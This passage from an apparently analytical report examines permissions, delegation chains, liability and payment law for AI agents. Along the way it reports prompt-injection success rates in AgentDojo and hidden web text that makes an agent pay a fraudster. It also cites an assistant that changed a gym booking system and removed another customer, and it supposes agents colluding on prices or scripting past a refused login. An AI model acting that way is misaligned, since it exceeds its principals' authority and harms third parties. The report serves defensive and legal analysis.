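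This policy is blunt because it depends on what the agent has read, not on what the message contains. Once the agent opens the ledger, even a note thanking a supplier scores 0.8 for the rest of the task and needs approval.

Another proposed policy blocks a high-risk agent's external actions unless human approval appears somewhere in the path. As written, it has the same flaw as a broad token. If a manager approves one email at nine o'clock, that approval is still in the path when the agent sends a payment at eleven. The firm would need a rule that ties each approval to a particular action.

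When several policies apply, the engine combines their scores:

v = 1 − (1 − π<sub>1</sub>)(1 − π<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − π<sub>n</sub>)

Kaptein and colleagues describe the result as the probability that the action violates at least one policy. Scores of 0.8 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.9. The formula is correct only if the violations are independent. Violations of two policies that react to the same ledger entry are not independent, so the true probability in this example could be as low as 0.8. They acknowledge a related problem, that many low scores can add up and block an action that no single policy would block.

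The engine always gives the same answer for the same inputs, so an auditor can later reproduce each decision, which would be useful in court. But the paper reports no experiments, and two of its three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing such an engine. Kyvvu's product treats the scores as severity ratings because nobody yet has the data to turn them into probabilities. The engine also has to monitor every action. An agent that runs its own code might bypass it, so the firm would still have to restrict that ability separately.

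### AgentWarden: hiding the tools a task does not need

Sidik and Rokach try to reduce an agent's reach before the task begins. Their system, AgentWarden, works with OpenClaw, the personal assistant that IMDA used as a case study. By default, OpenClaw offers at least 15 tools in every session, even if the user only wants a summary of a document. AgentWarden has three parts:

- A governor identifies the type of task, tells the agent about only the tools that the task needs, and disables the others.
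- A router inspects each tool call before it takes effect and blocks dangerous ones.
- A learning component studies past sessions to find the smallest set of tools that still completes each type of task.

For summaries, the governor cut the number of tools from 15 to 4. In a test with 400 ordinary tasks and 100 hostile ones, the router blocked all 70 attempts to run system commands and all eight attempts to create further agents. Of the hostile tasks, the router stopped 38, the language model refused 54, and the other eight did not lead to a dangerous tool call.

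The learning component was less successful. In a comparison over 100 tasks, AgentWarden's fixed rules reduced the average number of tools visible to an agent from 13 to 5.8, and its learned policy reduced it to 4.5. But in later testing, both trained versions allowed only a memory search for every type of task, so the system had to return to the fixed rules. A firm could get most of the benefit by writing a short list of tools for each job.

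AgentWarden gave almost no protection against prompt injection in AgentDojo, a standard test of such attacks. Of 949 attacks, 90.3% succeeded without AgentWarden and 88.9% succeeded with it. In the banking tasks, the rate was 92.4% either way. Sidik and Rokach explain that these attacks enter through what the agent reads, whereas AgentWarden controls the tools the agent calls.

The banking result matters most for the purchasing agent, which needs its payment tool. A system that controls only which tools are offered has to leave the payment tool available, and a fraudster can then misuse it. The firm needs a narrower permission within the tool, such as one that allows payments only to bank accounts the firm has already verified.

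### "Exceeding authorised access" after *Van Buren*

The CFAA, the American anti-hacking law in Amazon's case against Perplexity, also covers people who are authorised to use a computer but exceed that authorisation. An agent that starts with limited access and ends with more resembles these people. The leading case is *Van Buren v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, searched a licence-plate database in return for money, although he was allowed to use it only for police work.

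The Court ruled by six votes to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access. Under its reading, people exceed their access when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases. If they are allowed to obtain the information, having a bad reason for looking at it does not exceed their access. The Court compared the test to a gate that is either up or down.

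An OAuth scope works much like one of these gates. Suppose a supplier's MCP server gives the purchasing agent the scope "orders:read", and the firm uses the order history to prepare a lawsuit against the supplier. The gate was up, though the supplier may dislike how the firm used the data. The result could be different if the server refused the agent access, and the agent then found a password in an old email and wrote a script to get in. In that case the gate was down, but the supplier would still have to prove that somebody at the firm intended the access.

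Granting an agent broad credentials therefore weakens an anti-hacking claim by the organisation that granted them, because an agent that uses a scope it holds has probably not exceeded its access. It also strengthens a negligence claim against that organisation by anyone harmed as a result.

The Court left open whether a gate must be technical or can also come from a contract or policy. Many limits on agents exist only in writing. A supplier's terms might allow an agent to see only its own firm's orders, while its token gives access to every customer's. An Australian incident raises the same question. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that an AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. If an American court looked only at technical barriers,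 the outcome could depend on whether the software had allowed the change. The user had not approved these steps, so they would also have a good argument that they lacked intent.

### Is a hurried click valid consent?

Kaptein and colleagues warn that a reviewer who has to read a long text under time pressure may approve it without scrutiny, but they do not measure how often this happens. In a 2012 study of Android phone permissions, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of users paid attention to the permissions screen when they installed an app. Only 3% of those surveyed online could answer all three questions about what the permissions meant. The clerk may pay more attention to the ledger request, since it appears when the agent needs it and concerns the clerk's own work, unless the clerk has already seen dozens of requests that day.

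Clicking "allow" gives consent in the OAuth sense, which only means that someone approved the token. Under the EU's GDPR, consent must come from the person whose data the organisation will use. The ledger contains the names and payments of employees and self-employed suppliers, and the clerk cannot consent for them. The firm needs another legal basis, such as its legitimate interest in checking invoices.

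The user's click matters more when a consumer connects a personal assistant to their own email. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Clicking a button is a clear action, so haste alone does not make consent invalid. A court would look mainly at how the company presented the request. A screen that combines ten unrelated permissions under one button may fail the requirement that consent be specific, and most people would understand very little from a label such as "files:*". The company must be able to prove that consent was valid and must make withdrawing it as easy as giving it. MCP's procedure has no step for withdrawal, so the company has to provide one. Even valid consent from the user would not cover the friends and colleagues whose messages are in the inbox.

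The GDPR also limits the firm's access to personal data, even if someone has clicked to approve that access. Organisations may use only the personal data they need for a purpose, and their systems must apply that limit by default, including to who can access the data. If the purchasing agent can open payroll records it does not need, the firm may be in breach even if the agent never opens them. Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs, is therefore close to a legal duty for personal data.

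### Least privilege as a standard of care

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) is probably the best published evidence of reasonable care for a negligence claim against a deployer. Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote it, and CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on 1 May.

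The guidance calls strict adherence to least privilege "critical" and tells organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Several of its recommendations concern permissions that change during a task:

- Agents should not be able to modify their own privileges.
- Systems should check permissions at each action, because an attacker can exploit an old "allow" decision.
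- Operators should log changes in privileges and audit them regularly.
- An agent that meets an uncertain situation should stop and refer it to a person.

One scenario in the guidance closely resembles the purchasing agent. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts to avoid delays, and reviews the permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, then alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. After May 2026, a firm would struggle to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable.

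The guidance is not law, and a court could find that a firm took reasonable care without following all of it. Some of it is stricter than ordinary business practice. For example, its advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks would rule out many agents that pay invoices. A court would be more likely to rely on its specific advice about permissions, because Singapore's framework and MCP's security guide both make similar recommendations.

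A deployer probably could not avoid liability just by showing that broad tokens are common and that clients following the MCP specification request every listed scope when a server specifies none. This evidence would help, but American courts have long accepted that a whole industry can be careless. In a well-known 1932 case, a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for lacking working radios, although few tugs then carried them.

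The cost of narrower permissions also matters. Under a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. Suppose narrowing the purchasing agent's token costs the firm $1,500 a year in staff time and reduces the yearly chance of a $100,000 loss from 3% to 1%. The expected saving is $2,000 a year, so a firm that didn't spend the $1,500 would look careless.

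The claimant must also prove that narrower permissions would have prevented the loss. This is easy to prove if an attacker used the agent to open payroll records it had no reason to reach, but harder if a false invoice tricked the agent into paying through the tool it needed for its work. The firm could cite AgentWarden's banking result to argue that a shorter list of tools would have made no difference. The claimant would answer that least privilege also applies to what each tool can do, and that the firm could have limited payments to verified accounts.

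Supplier B, whose price the agent disclosed, would do better to sue for breach of contract. The firm promised to keep the price confidential, so supplier B would not usually have to show that the firm was careless. It would still have to prove how the price leaked and what loss it suffered as a result. MCP's security guide advises servers to log each request for a wider scope and what the authorisation server granted. Supplier B could use that log to establish when the agent gained access to the ledger, but would also need the agent's own records to connect the ledger to the email.

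## Google DeepMind's delegation proposal: tasks passed from agent to agent

An agent can pass part of its work to another agent, as well as call tools through the Model Context Protocol, and the second agent may pass some of that work on again. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (February 2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, proposes rules for such chains. It treats delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as a division of work. The paper presents a design and reports no experiments. Much of it concerns open markets in which agents bid to do work for one another, and these markets are still at an early stage.

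Suppose the purchasing firm wants to send two employees to a trade fair and gives its purchasing agent $2,000 to arrange the trip. The agent hires a research agent to compare hotels and trains, and a booking agent to reserve them. The booking agent hires a rail agent to buy the train tickets. A different company runs each of the three hired agents.

### Choosing an agent and agreeing terms

Under the proposal, the purchasing agent first divides the task into parts whose results somebody can check. If it can't check a part, it has to divide that part further before handing it over. An instruction such as "Buy two return tickets for under $500" is easy to check. Because "Find the best hotel" is harder to check, the agent might instead ask for three hotels within a kilometre of the fair, with their prices.

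The agent then advertises each part, and other agents bid for it. The delegating agent compares the bidders' prices, speed and privacy guarantees, and checks digital certificates of their skills. It can also consult their records on past tasks, although Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could improve its record by accepting only easy work. They accept that the overhead of this process may exceed the value of small, routine tasks.

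Before the work starts, the two sides agree on how to check the result, how often the hired agent will report, how much it may decide for itself, and what penalties apply. The terms should also protect the hired agent, for example by requiring payment if the other side cancels. Tomašev and colleagues would write the terms as a smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically, which would hold the payment until the result passes the check. Legally, the companies would be the parties to this contract.

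### Monitoring, permissions and revocation

The purchasing agent can either check only the final result or monitor the work as it proceeds. Monitoring takes more resources but makes sense for long or critical tasks. It is harder further down the chain, because the purchasing agent has no contract with the rail agent and the booking agent may withhold its supplier's identity. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest that the booking agent check the rail agent's work and send a signed report up the chain. The signature proves who wrote the report but not that it is true, so the purchasing agent has to trust the booking agent's checks. An outside body could certify that the booking agent carries them out properly.

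Each time an agent delegates a subtask, it should pass on only the access that the subtask needs, down to particular rows of a table or a single operation. Tomašev and colleagues add "meta-permissions", which control the permissions an agent may grant to others. For instance, the booking agent might be allowed to use the travellers' passport numbers but not to share them. An agent can be good at a job without being able to judge whether another agent is trustworthy, so it may need an outside verifier to approve the transfer.

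If an agent's reputation suddenly drops or a monitor detects suspicious behaviour, the system should cancel its access all along the chain. This would limit the damage from a compromised agent but could not return money already spent. It could also be abused. Tomašev and colleagues list false complaints against competitors among the threats to these markets, and a rival could use such complaints to get the booking company's agent cut off halfway through the job.

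### What the Agent2Agent protocol carries

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which came from Google, is a common standard for messages between agents. It has four main elements, according to the Agentic AI Foundation:

- **An agent card** describes what an agent can do, how to reach it and how to prove one's identity to it.
- **A task** has an identifier, a history and a current state.
- **A message** contains text, files or structured data.
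- **An artifact** is the finished product, such as a booking confirmation.

AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that version 1.0, released in March 2026, also lets an agent pause a task and request authorisation. If the train tickets cost $520, the rail agent can pause its task. The booking and purchasing agents can then pause theirs in turn, until the request reaches a clerk at the firm.

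The A2A protocol does not define what the clerk's approval covers, how long it lasts or how anyone revokes it. An A2A message also has no field for the requested operation, so the receiving agent has to infer it from the text. Software enforcing a rule that the booking agent may buy tickets but not cancel them would have no definite instruction to check. AGNTCY's criticism of these omissions is fair, since the protocol's own text leaves these matters to implementers, but AGNTCY also offers an identity system meant to fill part of the gap.

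A month before A2A reached version 1.0, Tomašev and colleagues found that it accepted a task as complete without verification and had no structured way to agree on scope, cost and liability in advance. They suggest adding fields for bids and for the evidence that a finished task must include.

### Checking authority at every request

Tomašev and colleagues ask when an agent should delegate and to whom. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026), a June paper from a Huawei research centre in Germany, covers how a computer system should enforce a delegation once somebody has made it. It describes six types of delegation.

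| Type of delegation | Example from the trade-fair trip |
|---|---|
| Full | The agent may do anything the employee who appointed it may do |
| Scoped | The agent may open only the travel folder |
| Conditional | The agent may act only from the company's network |
| Depth-bounded | The agent may hire others, but they may not hire anyone |
| Temporal | The authority ends on Friday |
| Group | Two managers must approve |

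Their system keeps a live map of people, agents and delegations. When an agent tries to open a file, the system checks three conditions:

1. A person has permission to open the file.
2. An unbroken chain of valid delegations runs from that person to the agent.
3. The agent has an active session in a scope that covers the file.

Ibrahim and Li prove that the system grants access to an agent only if all three are true. When one delegation is removed, every agent that depended on it loses access at the next check, with no wait for a token to expire. In tests with artificial data, the median check took under seven milliseconds, even with more than 780,000 recorded relationships. Some checks were much slower, and in the largest tests the average check took about twice as long as in the same system without agents.

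The three conditions concern the person at the top of the chain and the agent at the bottom, and do not require the agents in between to have had access to the same file. Suppose the firm restricts the booking agent to the travel folder, but somebody registers the rail agent's session under a scope that covers all staff files. The check could then succeed even though the rail agent would have more access than the agent that hired it. Ibrahim and Li leave each system's designer to define when one scope is narrower than another. They also assume a central system that all the agents trust, which is easier to arrange within one firm than among four companies.

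### Four agents and $2,000

To prevent this, the firm can extend the World Economic Forum's delegation rule from two agents to the whole chain. The rail agent then gets only the permissions that it and every agent above it all hold.

| Permission | Purchasing agent | Booking agent | Rail agent | Rail agent on this task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See the travellers' names | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read staff calendars | Yes | No | Yes | No |
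| Pay for train tickets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pay for car hire | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The rule applies to the firm's data and money, but it should not apply to the rail agent's own connection to the ticketing system, because the booking agent hired the rail agent for that access, which the other agents lack.

Money needs a further rule, because spending uses it up. *Agent Contracts* and similar proposals require the budgets an agent hands out to fit within its own. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) includes the agent's own spending in the sum:

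own spending + budgets given to other agents ≤ own budget

The purchasing agent could split $2,000 by keeping $300 for entry to the fair, giving the research agent $200 and giving the booking agent $1,500. The booking agent could then keep $1,000 of its $1,500 for the hotel and give the rail agent $500.

Now suppose the purchasing agent passes the full $2,000 limit to each of the other agents, and each agent checks only its own spending. The purchasing agent spends $300, the research agent $200, the booking agent $1,400 and the rail agent $700. Each agent is within the limit, but together they have spent $2,600. The four could spend up to $8,000.

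Without any budget, the loss can be far larger. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes two agents in a research system that kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days before anyone noticed, at a cost of $47,000. The paper also compares eight popular toolkits for building agents. All of them could limit the number of steps, but none had a rule that kept delegated budgets within the original one.

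Even correct budgets can fail if a message goes missing. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe a sequence that could happen on the trade-fair trip:

1. The rail agent sends a $500 payment, but the confirmation never arrives.
2. The booking agent assumes that the payment failed and takes the $500 back into its budget.
3. It spends the $500 on coach tickets.
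4. The original payment goes through.

The agents have now spent $2,500. Narrower permissions would not have helped, because the firm allowed both purchases. Zhu and Wang would keep the $500 reserved until the seller confirms whether it received the payment, or indefinitely if no one can find out. Their guarantee holds only if every payment passes through a gateway that enforces the rule. Tomašev and colleagues would cap the possible loss with a mandate, a signed record of what an agent may spend.

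### Accepting a task from another agent

An agent that accepts work faces a different risk, because the request may come from someone with no right to make it. For example, the rail agent might receive a message from an agent that claims to represent the purchasing firm and asks for two first-class tickets on the firm's account. The rail agent needs to check who sent the message, whether the firm authorised that sender, and whether the authority covers first-class tickets and is still in force.

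Current standards mainly address the first of these questions. An early version of the A2A specification requires the receiving agent to authenticate every request but does not specify how senders obtain their credentials. Agent cards can carry a digital signature, which shows that a card came from the company named on it. AGNTCY points out that verifying where an identity came from is separate from deciding whether to trust its issuer.

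The rail agent would need a record of the whole delegation chain to learn whether the firm authorised the purchase. Liu and Yuan (2025), in *Agent-to-Agent (A2A) Profile for OAuth Transaction Tokens*, proposed putting that record inside the access token, but their draft standard expired in April 2026. AGNTCY proposes that senders state the operation they want in a fixed format. The receiving agent would use this statement only to limit its own actions, since a dishonest sender could claim any authority. Neither measure would stop a fraudster who used prompt injection to make the real booking agent send a bad request.

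No court appears to have ruled on a case in which an AI agent accepted a task from an impostor. Under ordinary agency law, the firm would owe nothing for the tickets unless the impostor had apparent authority. The rail company would bear the cost if it could not recover the money from the impostor, so it has a good reason to check, even if no standard requires it to.

The result changes if the request came from the real booking company, acting beyond its authority. Under American law, a company that claims to act for someone else implicitly guarantees that it has the authority to do so. The booking company would have to compensate the rail company even if it had made an honest mistake. If the firm later learned of the purchase and still let its employees use the tickets, a court would probably find that it had ratified the purchase, or approved it after the fact, and was bound by it.

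### Subagents and shared liability

The Restatement defines a subagent as someone whom an agent appoints to do part of the agent's work and for whose conduct the agent is responsible to the principal. Courts do not appear to have applied this rule to a chain of AI agents, but it can apply to the companies that run the agents.

The legal chain is shorter than the technical one because the purchasing agent is software, which is not an agent in law. When the purchasing agent hires the booking agent, the firm itself has hired the booking company. The booking company is probably the firm's agent if it makes reservations in the firm's name, and the rail company is then a subagent. The research company only sells information, so it is probably an ordinary supplier.

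The booking company would therefore have to answer to the firm for the rail company's mistakes. The firm would have to honour purchases that the rail company made with proper authority. The booking company could rightfully hire the rail company only with the firm's consent, which a court might infer if booking services commonly use such specialists. The firm could avoid a dispute over consent by stating in its terms whether the booking company may subcontract.

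Tomašev and colleagues reach a similar result through contracts. The firm claims against the booking company, which then claims against the rail company. They write that the firm cannot hold the rail company liable because the two have no contract. That overstates American law, under which a subagent also owes duties to the principal. But the firm's contract with the booking company may be more useful in practice, depending on its terms. If the rail agent books the wrong date and the firm loses a $6,000 deal at the fair, a clause that limits the booking company's liability to its $100 fee could leave the firm with $100.

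Several companies may also contribute to the same harm. Suppose the booking and rail companies both handle a traveller's passport details carelessly, and an identity thief costs the traveller $10,000. A court finds the booking company 60% responsible and the rail company 40%, but the rail company is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the traveller can recover the full $10,000 from the booking company. If each company owes only its own share, the traveller gets $6,000. American states differ on which rule applies.

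### Processors and sub-processors

The EU's GDPR is closer to the first rule. A company that bears any responsibility for harm from unlawful data processing can be liable to the victim for all of the harm, and can then claim a share from the other companies responsible.

The GDPR also regulates the chain. If the firm is in the EU, it is the controller of its employees' data, because it decides why and how to use that data. A company that handles the data on the firm's behalf is a processor, and a company the processor hires for the same work is a sub-processor. A processor needs the controller's written authorisation before it hires a sub-processor. The authorisation can be general, but the processor must then tell the controller about each new sub-processor and give it a chance to object. In either case, the processor must impose the same data protection duties on the sub-processor, and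 it remains fully liable to the controller if the sub-processor fails to meet them.

These rules are hard to apply in a market where an agent chooses the best bid within seconds, because the firm has no real chance to read a notice and object. The firm could solve this by approving a list of companies in advance and restricting the agents to it. European data protection regulators also expect controllers to be able to identify every sub-processor in a chain. The booking agent therefore could not lawfully keep its supplier secret from the firm, although Tomašev and colleagues expect some agents to have reason to.

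Airlines and hotels in the chain usually count as controllers rather than processors because they use customers' data for their own purposes. The rail company might count as a controller too. A processor that starts using the data for its own purposes, such as advertising, becomes a controller for that use. No regulator seems to have published a decision on these roles in a chain of AI agents, so companies have to apply the rules written for ordinary subcontractors.

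### When agents coordinate prices

Competition law becomes relevant when agents that work for rivals deal with each other. Tomašev and colleagues list price-fixing among the threats to agent markets. Suppose five booking agents would normally bid between $100 and $140 for the trade-fair job, but they exchange messages and none bids below $150. If people at the five companies had agreed on that minimum, it would be a cartel, even if software carried it out. In 2015 an American seller of posters pleaded guilty to fixing prices with competitors through pricing software.

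No court appears to have decided a case in which AI agents made such an agreement without their companies' knowledge. The nearest European decision may be *Eturas* (2016), about a Lithuanian travel-booking platform. The operator sent travel agencies a message announcing a cap on discounts, and the software then applied the cap. The EU's Court of Justice held that courts could presume that agencies which knew of the message had taken part, unless they objected publicly or reported it. Courts could not presume that an agency had read the message merely because the operator had sent it. If only an agency's AI agent had read the message, a court would have to decide whether that meant the agency knew of it.

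*VM Remonts*, another decision from 2016, is closer to a delegation chain. A subcontractor in Latvia helped three companies prepare bids for the same public contract, and used one company's prices to set the other two bids. The Court of Justice held that a company could be liable for what an independent contractor did if it controlled the contractor, if it knew of the collusion and meant to contribute, or if it could reasonably have foreseen the collusion and accepted the risk.

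Under that test, a firm that hires the same research agent as its main competitor should ask whether the agent keeps the two firms' information separate. If the agent uses one firm's confidential prices to advise the other, both firms may have a problem. Kaptein and colleagues note that agents can break a rule together even when each stays within its permissions, so checking each agent separately might not reveal the exchange.

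The law restricts agents much less when they keep prices high without communicating, because American and European law generally prohibit this only if competitors have some form of agreement or contact. If each booking agent independently learns that cutting its price leads the others to cut theirs, and so keeps its price high, customers pay more, but there may be no offence.

### Does responsibility thin out along the chain?

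The main objection to long chains is that they can leave nobody clearly at fault. Suppose the firm asks for a trip that costs less than $2,000. The booking agent asks for the cheapest train tickets, and the rail agent buys seats on a train that arrives after the fair has closed. Each agent followed its instructions. Tomašev and colleagues call this an "accountability vacuum", and they doubt that a user can reasonably audit an agent several steps away. Errors also accumulate. If each of three handovers preserves the user's intention 95% of the time, the intention survives all three about 86% of the time.

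One reply is that the first deployer stays responsible, because it started the chain and chose the first company in it. The GDPR treats controllers similarly, as does the British regulators' joint statement for companies that offer agents to consumers. This gives victims a defendant they can find and the deployer a reason to choose its suppliers carefully.

The reply is right about the firm's own contracts and data, but it does not cover every loss. Under common law, a customer is generally not liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, so if the rail company's agent disrupts a stranger's computer system while buying the tickets, the stranger may have to identify the rail company and sue it directly. The first deployer may also be a consumer who had no practical control over what happened. Tomašev and colleagues warn against placing people in a chain merely to take the blame.

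Google DeepMind proposes "liability firebreaks", set points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. Only a company can accept liability, so the agent's promise is worth no more than that company's assets and insurance. A booking company might accept the risk on a $2,000 trip in return for a slightly higher fee. It would probably refuse if the chain could spend $2 million, and a person would then have to decide whether the work should continue.

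The firm can also keep the chain short. With Ibrahim and Li's depth limit set to one, the purchasing agent could have hired the booking agent, but the booking agent would have had to buy the train tickets itself.

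## ChatGPT Wallet and signed mandates: agents that spend money

ChatGPT Wallet is a payment service that lets OpenAI's agents buy things with a user's card. OpenAI launched it on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. For now, the user has to approve every purchase. OpenAI expects users to later let agents make purchases without individual approval, within limits the users set in advance. Google has published a protocol for recording such limits in signed mandates.

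The agents that planned the trade-fair trip could overspend because nobody added up their budgets. An agent can also stay within its budget and buy the wrong thing. Payment law deals mainly with whether somebody authorised a payment, so it offers much less help to a user who authorised the spending but did not get what they asked for.

### How a Wallet purchase works

The Wallet works inside "dots", OpenAI's personal agents, and is available first to adults in the United States who subscribe to ChatGPT Pro. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) describes the process:

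1. The user adds a card once.
2. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card.
3. The user approves the purchase with a security check, such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan. This creates a record of what the user authorised.
4. The card network issues a payment token, which is a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date.
5. The agent pays the merchant with the token, and the charge goes to the real card.

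Neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real card number. (A payment token is different from the access tokens that agents use to connect to tools.)

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents the user's check on every purchase as a security feature. If a malicious web page gets the agent to buy from a different seller, the user has a chance to notice. The protection is weaker for a user who approves purchases without reading them. The check also has legal value, because a user who saw the items and the total would find it hard to deny authorising the purchase.

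The user buys directly from the merchant, which keeps control of pricing, delivery, returns and customer service. Card issuers still handle eligible disputes, such as a complaint about a defective item. If the agent orders something the user didn't want and the merchant delivers it as ordered, the user has no obvious complaint against the merchant.

A purchase also requires the merchant to accept the agent. Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, explains that shops have designed their defences to stop automated purchases, so their fraud filters may reject legitimate ones. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, notes that some retailers ban agents altogether.

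The Wallet is OpenAI's second attempt at handling users' purchases. In autumn 2025 the company launched Instant Checkout, which let users buy products inside a chat. It soon changed its approach, and by March 2026 it had introduced a redesigned service for finding and comparing products, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026).

Users may not always have to approve each purchase. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and the founder of Integria AI, argues in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026) that they shouldn't have to, because an agent that always has to ask is only "a faster checkout button". OpenAI expects users to approve spending limits, product categories or time periods in advance. It had already agreed with Visa in June to develop such payments. Under that plan, users would set the limits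 and Visa would handle fraud detection, chargebacks and refunds, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026).

### Google's signed mandates

Once users stop approving each purchase, merchants and banks need other evidence of what the agent may buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses digitally signed records, called mandates, as that evidence. The user's phone signs a mandate with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If somebody changes the price afterwards, the signature no longer matches.

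In the first version of AP2, which Google announced in September 2025, a purchase with the user present works as follows:

1. The agent records the user's request in an intent mandate.
2. The merchant prepares a cart mandate, which lists the items, the price and the terms, and signs it.
3. The user reviews the cart and signs it too.
4. A payment mandate tells the card network and the card issuer that an agent took part and that the user was present.

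The merchant's signature proves that it offered those items at that price, and the user's signature proves that somebody who could unlock the user's device approved them. ChatGPT Wallet collects roughly this evidence today.

If the user is absent, the signatures come in a different order:

1. The agent writes an intent mandate with the user's conditions, such as a price limit, acceptable merchants and an expiry date.
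2. The user signs it before the agent starts shopping.
3. The agent looks for an offer that meets the conditions.
4. The merchant signs a cart mandate, and the agent accepts it on the strength of the intent mandate. A merchant that is unsure may ask for the user to come back and confirm.
5. The payment mandate tells the network and the issuer that the user was absent.

The cart mandate now proves only what the merchant offered, because the user never saw it. The user's signature proves that they approved the conditions, so someone still has to decide whether the purchase met those conditions.

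### What a signature cannot prove

Suppose a traveller tells her agent to book a flight to Chicago for the weekend of 12 June and spend no more than $1,000. She signs an intent mandate and goes to work. The agent buys a non-refundable ticket for $900, but for the weekend of 19 June.

The signatures are genuine, the price is within the limit and the airline supplied the ticket the agent ordered. None of this proves that the agent understood the request. Wagman makes the same point about mandates in general. A signature also doesn't prove that the agent acted in the user's interest or that nobody paid it to favour a seller.

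AP2 partly deals with misunderstandings by including the agent's own summary of the request in the intent mandate. The summary's wording would matter a great deal in a dispute:

- If it gives the weekend of 12 June, the mandate is strong evidence that the agent made a mistake.
- If it gives the weekend of 19 June, the traveller signed the mistake, and the developer will argue that she should have read it.
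- If it says only "a weekend in June", the purchase met the recorded conditions, and the traveller has to prove her original instruction some other way.

Some conditions are easier to check than others. The first version of AP2 had a yes-or-no field for whether items must be refundable. If the traveller had set it to "yes", a program could have rejected the $900 ticket without knowing her plans. A condition such as "a convenient time for my sister's party" still depends on the agent's judgement.

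A US Department of Transportation rule may let the traveller get out of the booking without relying on payment law. It requires airlines either to hold a fare for 24 hours without payment or to allow free cancellation within 24 hours, if the customer books at least a week before departure. She has to notice the mistake in time, which is less likely when she did not make the booking herself. After 24 hours, her position depends first on whether the sale is binding under contract law, and then on how she paid.

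### Paying with an American debit card

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, protects American consumers when money leaves their bank accounts electronically. A transfer is "unauthorised" if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. If a thief steals the traveller's debit card and buys a $900 ticket, she owes at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft. If she reports it later, she can owe up to $500. If the thief only copied the card's details and she still has the card, she owes nothing, provided she reports the transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it. In either case, if she misses that 60-day deadline, she can be liable without limit for later transfers that a timely report would have prevented.

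These limits do not apply to spending by someone the consumer gave access to. If the traveller lends her brother her card to buy $50 of groceries and he spends $900, she is liable for all of it, unless she had already told the bank that he no longer had permission. The official commentary on Regulation E applies this rule to a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority given.

An agent that books the wrong weekend looks much like the brother, because the traveller gave it access and it misused that access. On this comparison, the bank owes her nothing for the ticket, but she can block further purchases by telling the bank to refuse them.

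### Is software a "person" with access?

The comparison is imperfect because Regulation E defines a person as a natural person or an organisation. Software is neither, so the exclusion for people with access does not literally cover it. But this alone does not entitle the traveller to a refund, because a transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the consumer initiated it. If the agent is a tool, as the appeal judges described Perplexity's shopping assistant, the traveller probably initiated the payment herself.

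A court could focus on the company that runs the software rather than the software itself. OpenAI, for example, is an organisation and so a person under Regulation E. If the traveller gave the company access to her account, the exclusion applies and she bears the loss. The result would be the same if the court treated the agent itself as a person.

The traveller's best argument is that she never gave the company access in the sense Regulation E requires. The exclusion covers someone to whom the consumer "furnished" an access device, meaning a card, code or other means of reaching the account. With a service like ChatGPT Wallet, the card network creates the payment token and the agent never receives the card details, so a court might accept that the network, not the traveller, supplied the device. She would then argue that the company had no actual authority to buy a ticket for 19 June, and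 that a ticket she cannot use is no benefit. The bank would reply that she set up the arrangement for this very purpose, and its position is probably stronger.

Whether the payment came from a person or a tool matters more after an attack. If a criminal steals the agent's login and pays himself, he has initiated the transfer without authority, and the usual limits should protect the traveller. Prompt injection is harder to classify. Suppose hidden text on a fake travel website causes the agent to pay $900 for a worthless ticket. The traveller would argue that the criminal initiated the payment through her agent. The bank would argue that he only deceived her tool, as in scams that trick people into sending money themselves. Banks often refuse refunds for those scams because the customer initiated the transfer.

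### Paying with an American credit card

Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50. Its definition of unauthorised use is narrower than Regulation E's, because the person who used the card must have had no actual, implied or *apparent* authority. If the traveller's own conduct led the airline to reasonably believe that the agent could buy the ticket, her private instruction about the date would not make the purchase unauthorised. The commentary on Regulation Z also makes cardholders liable when someone they trusted with a card exceeds their instructions.

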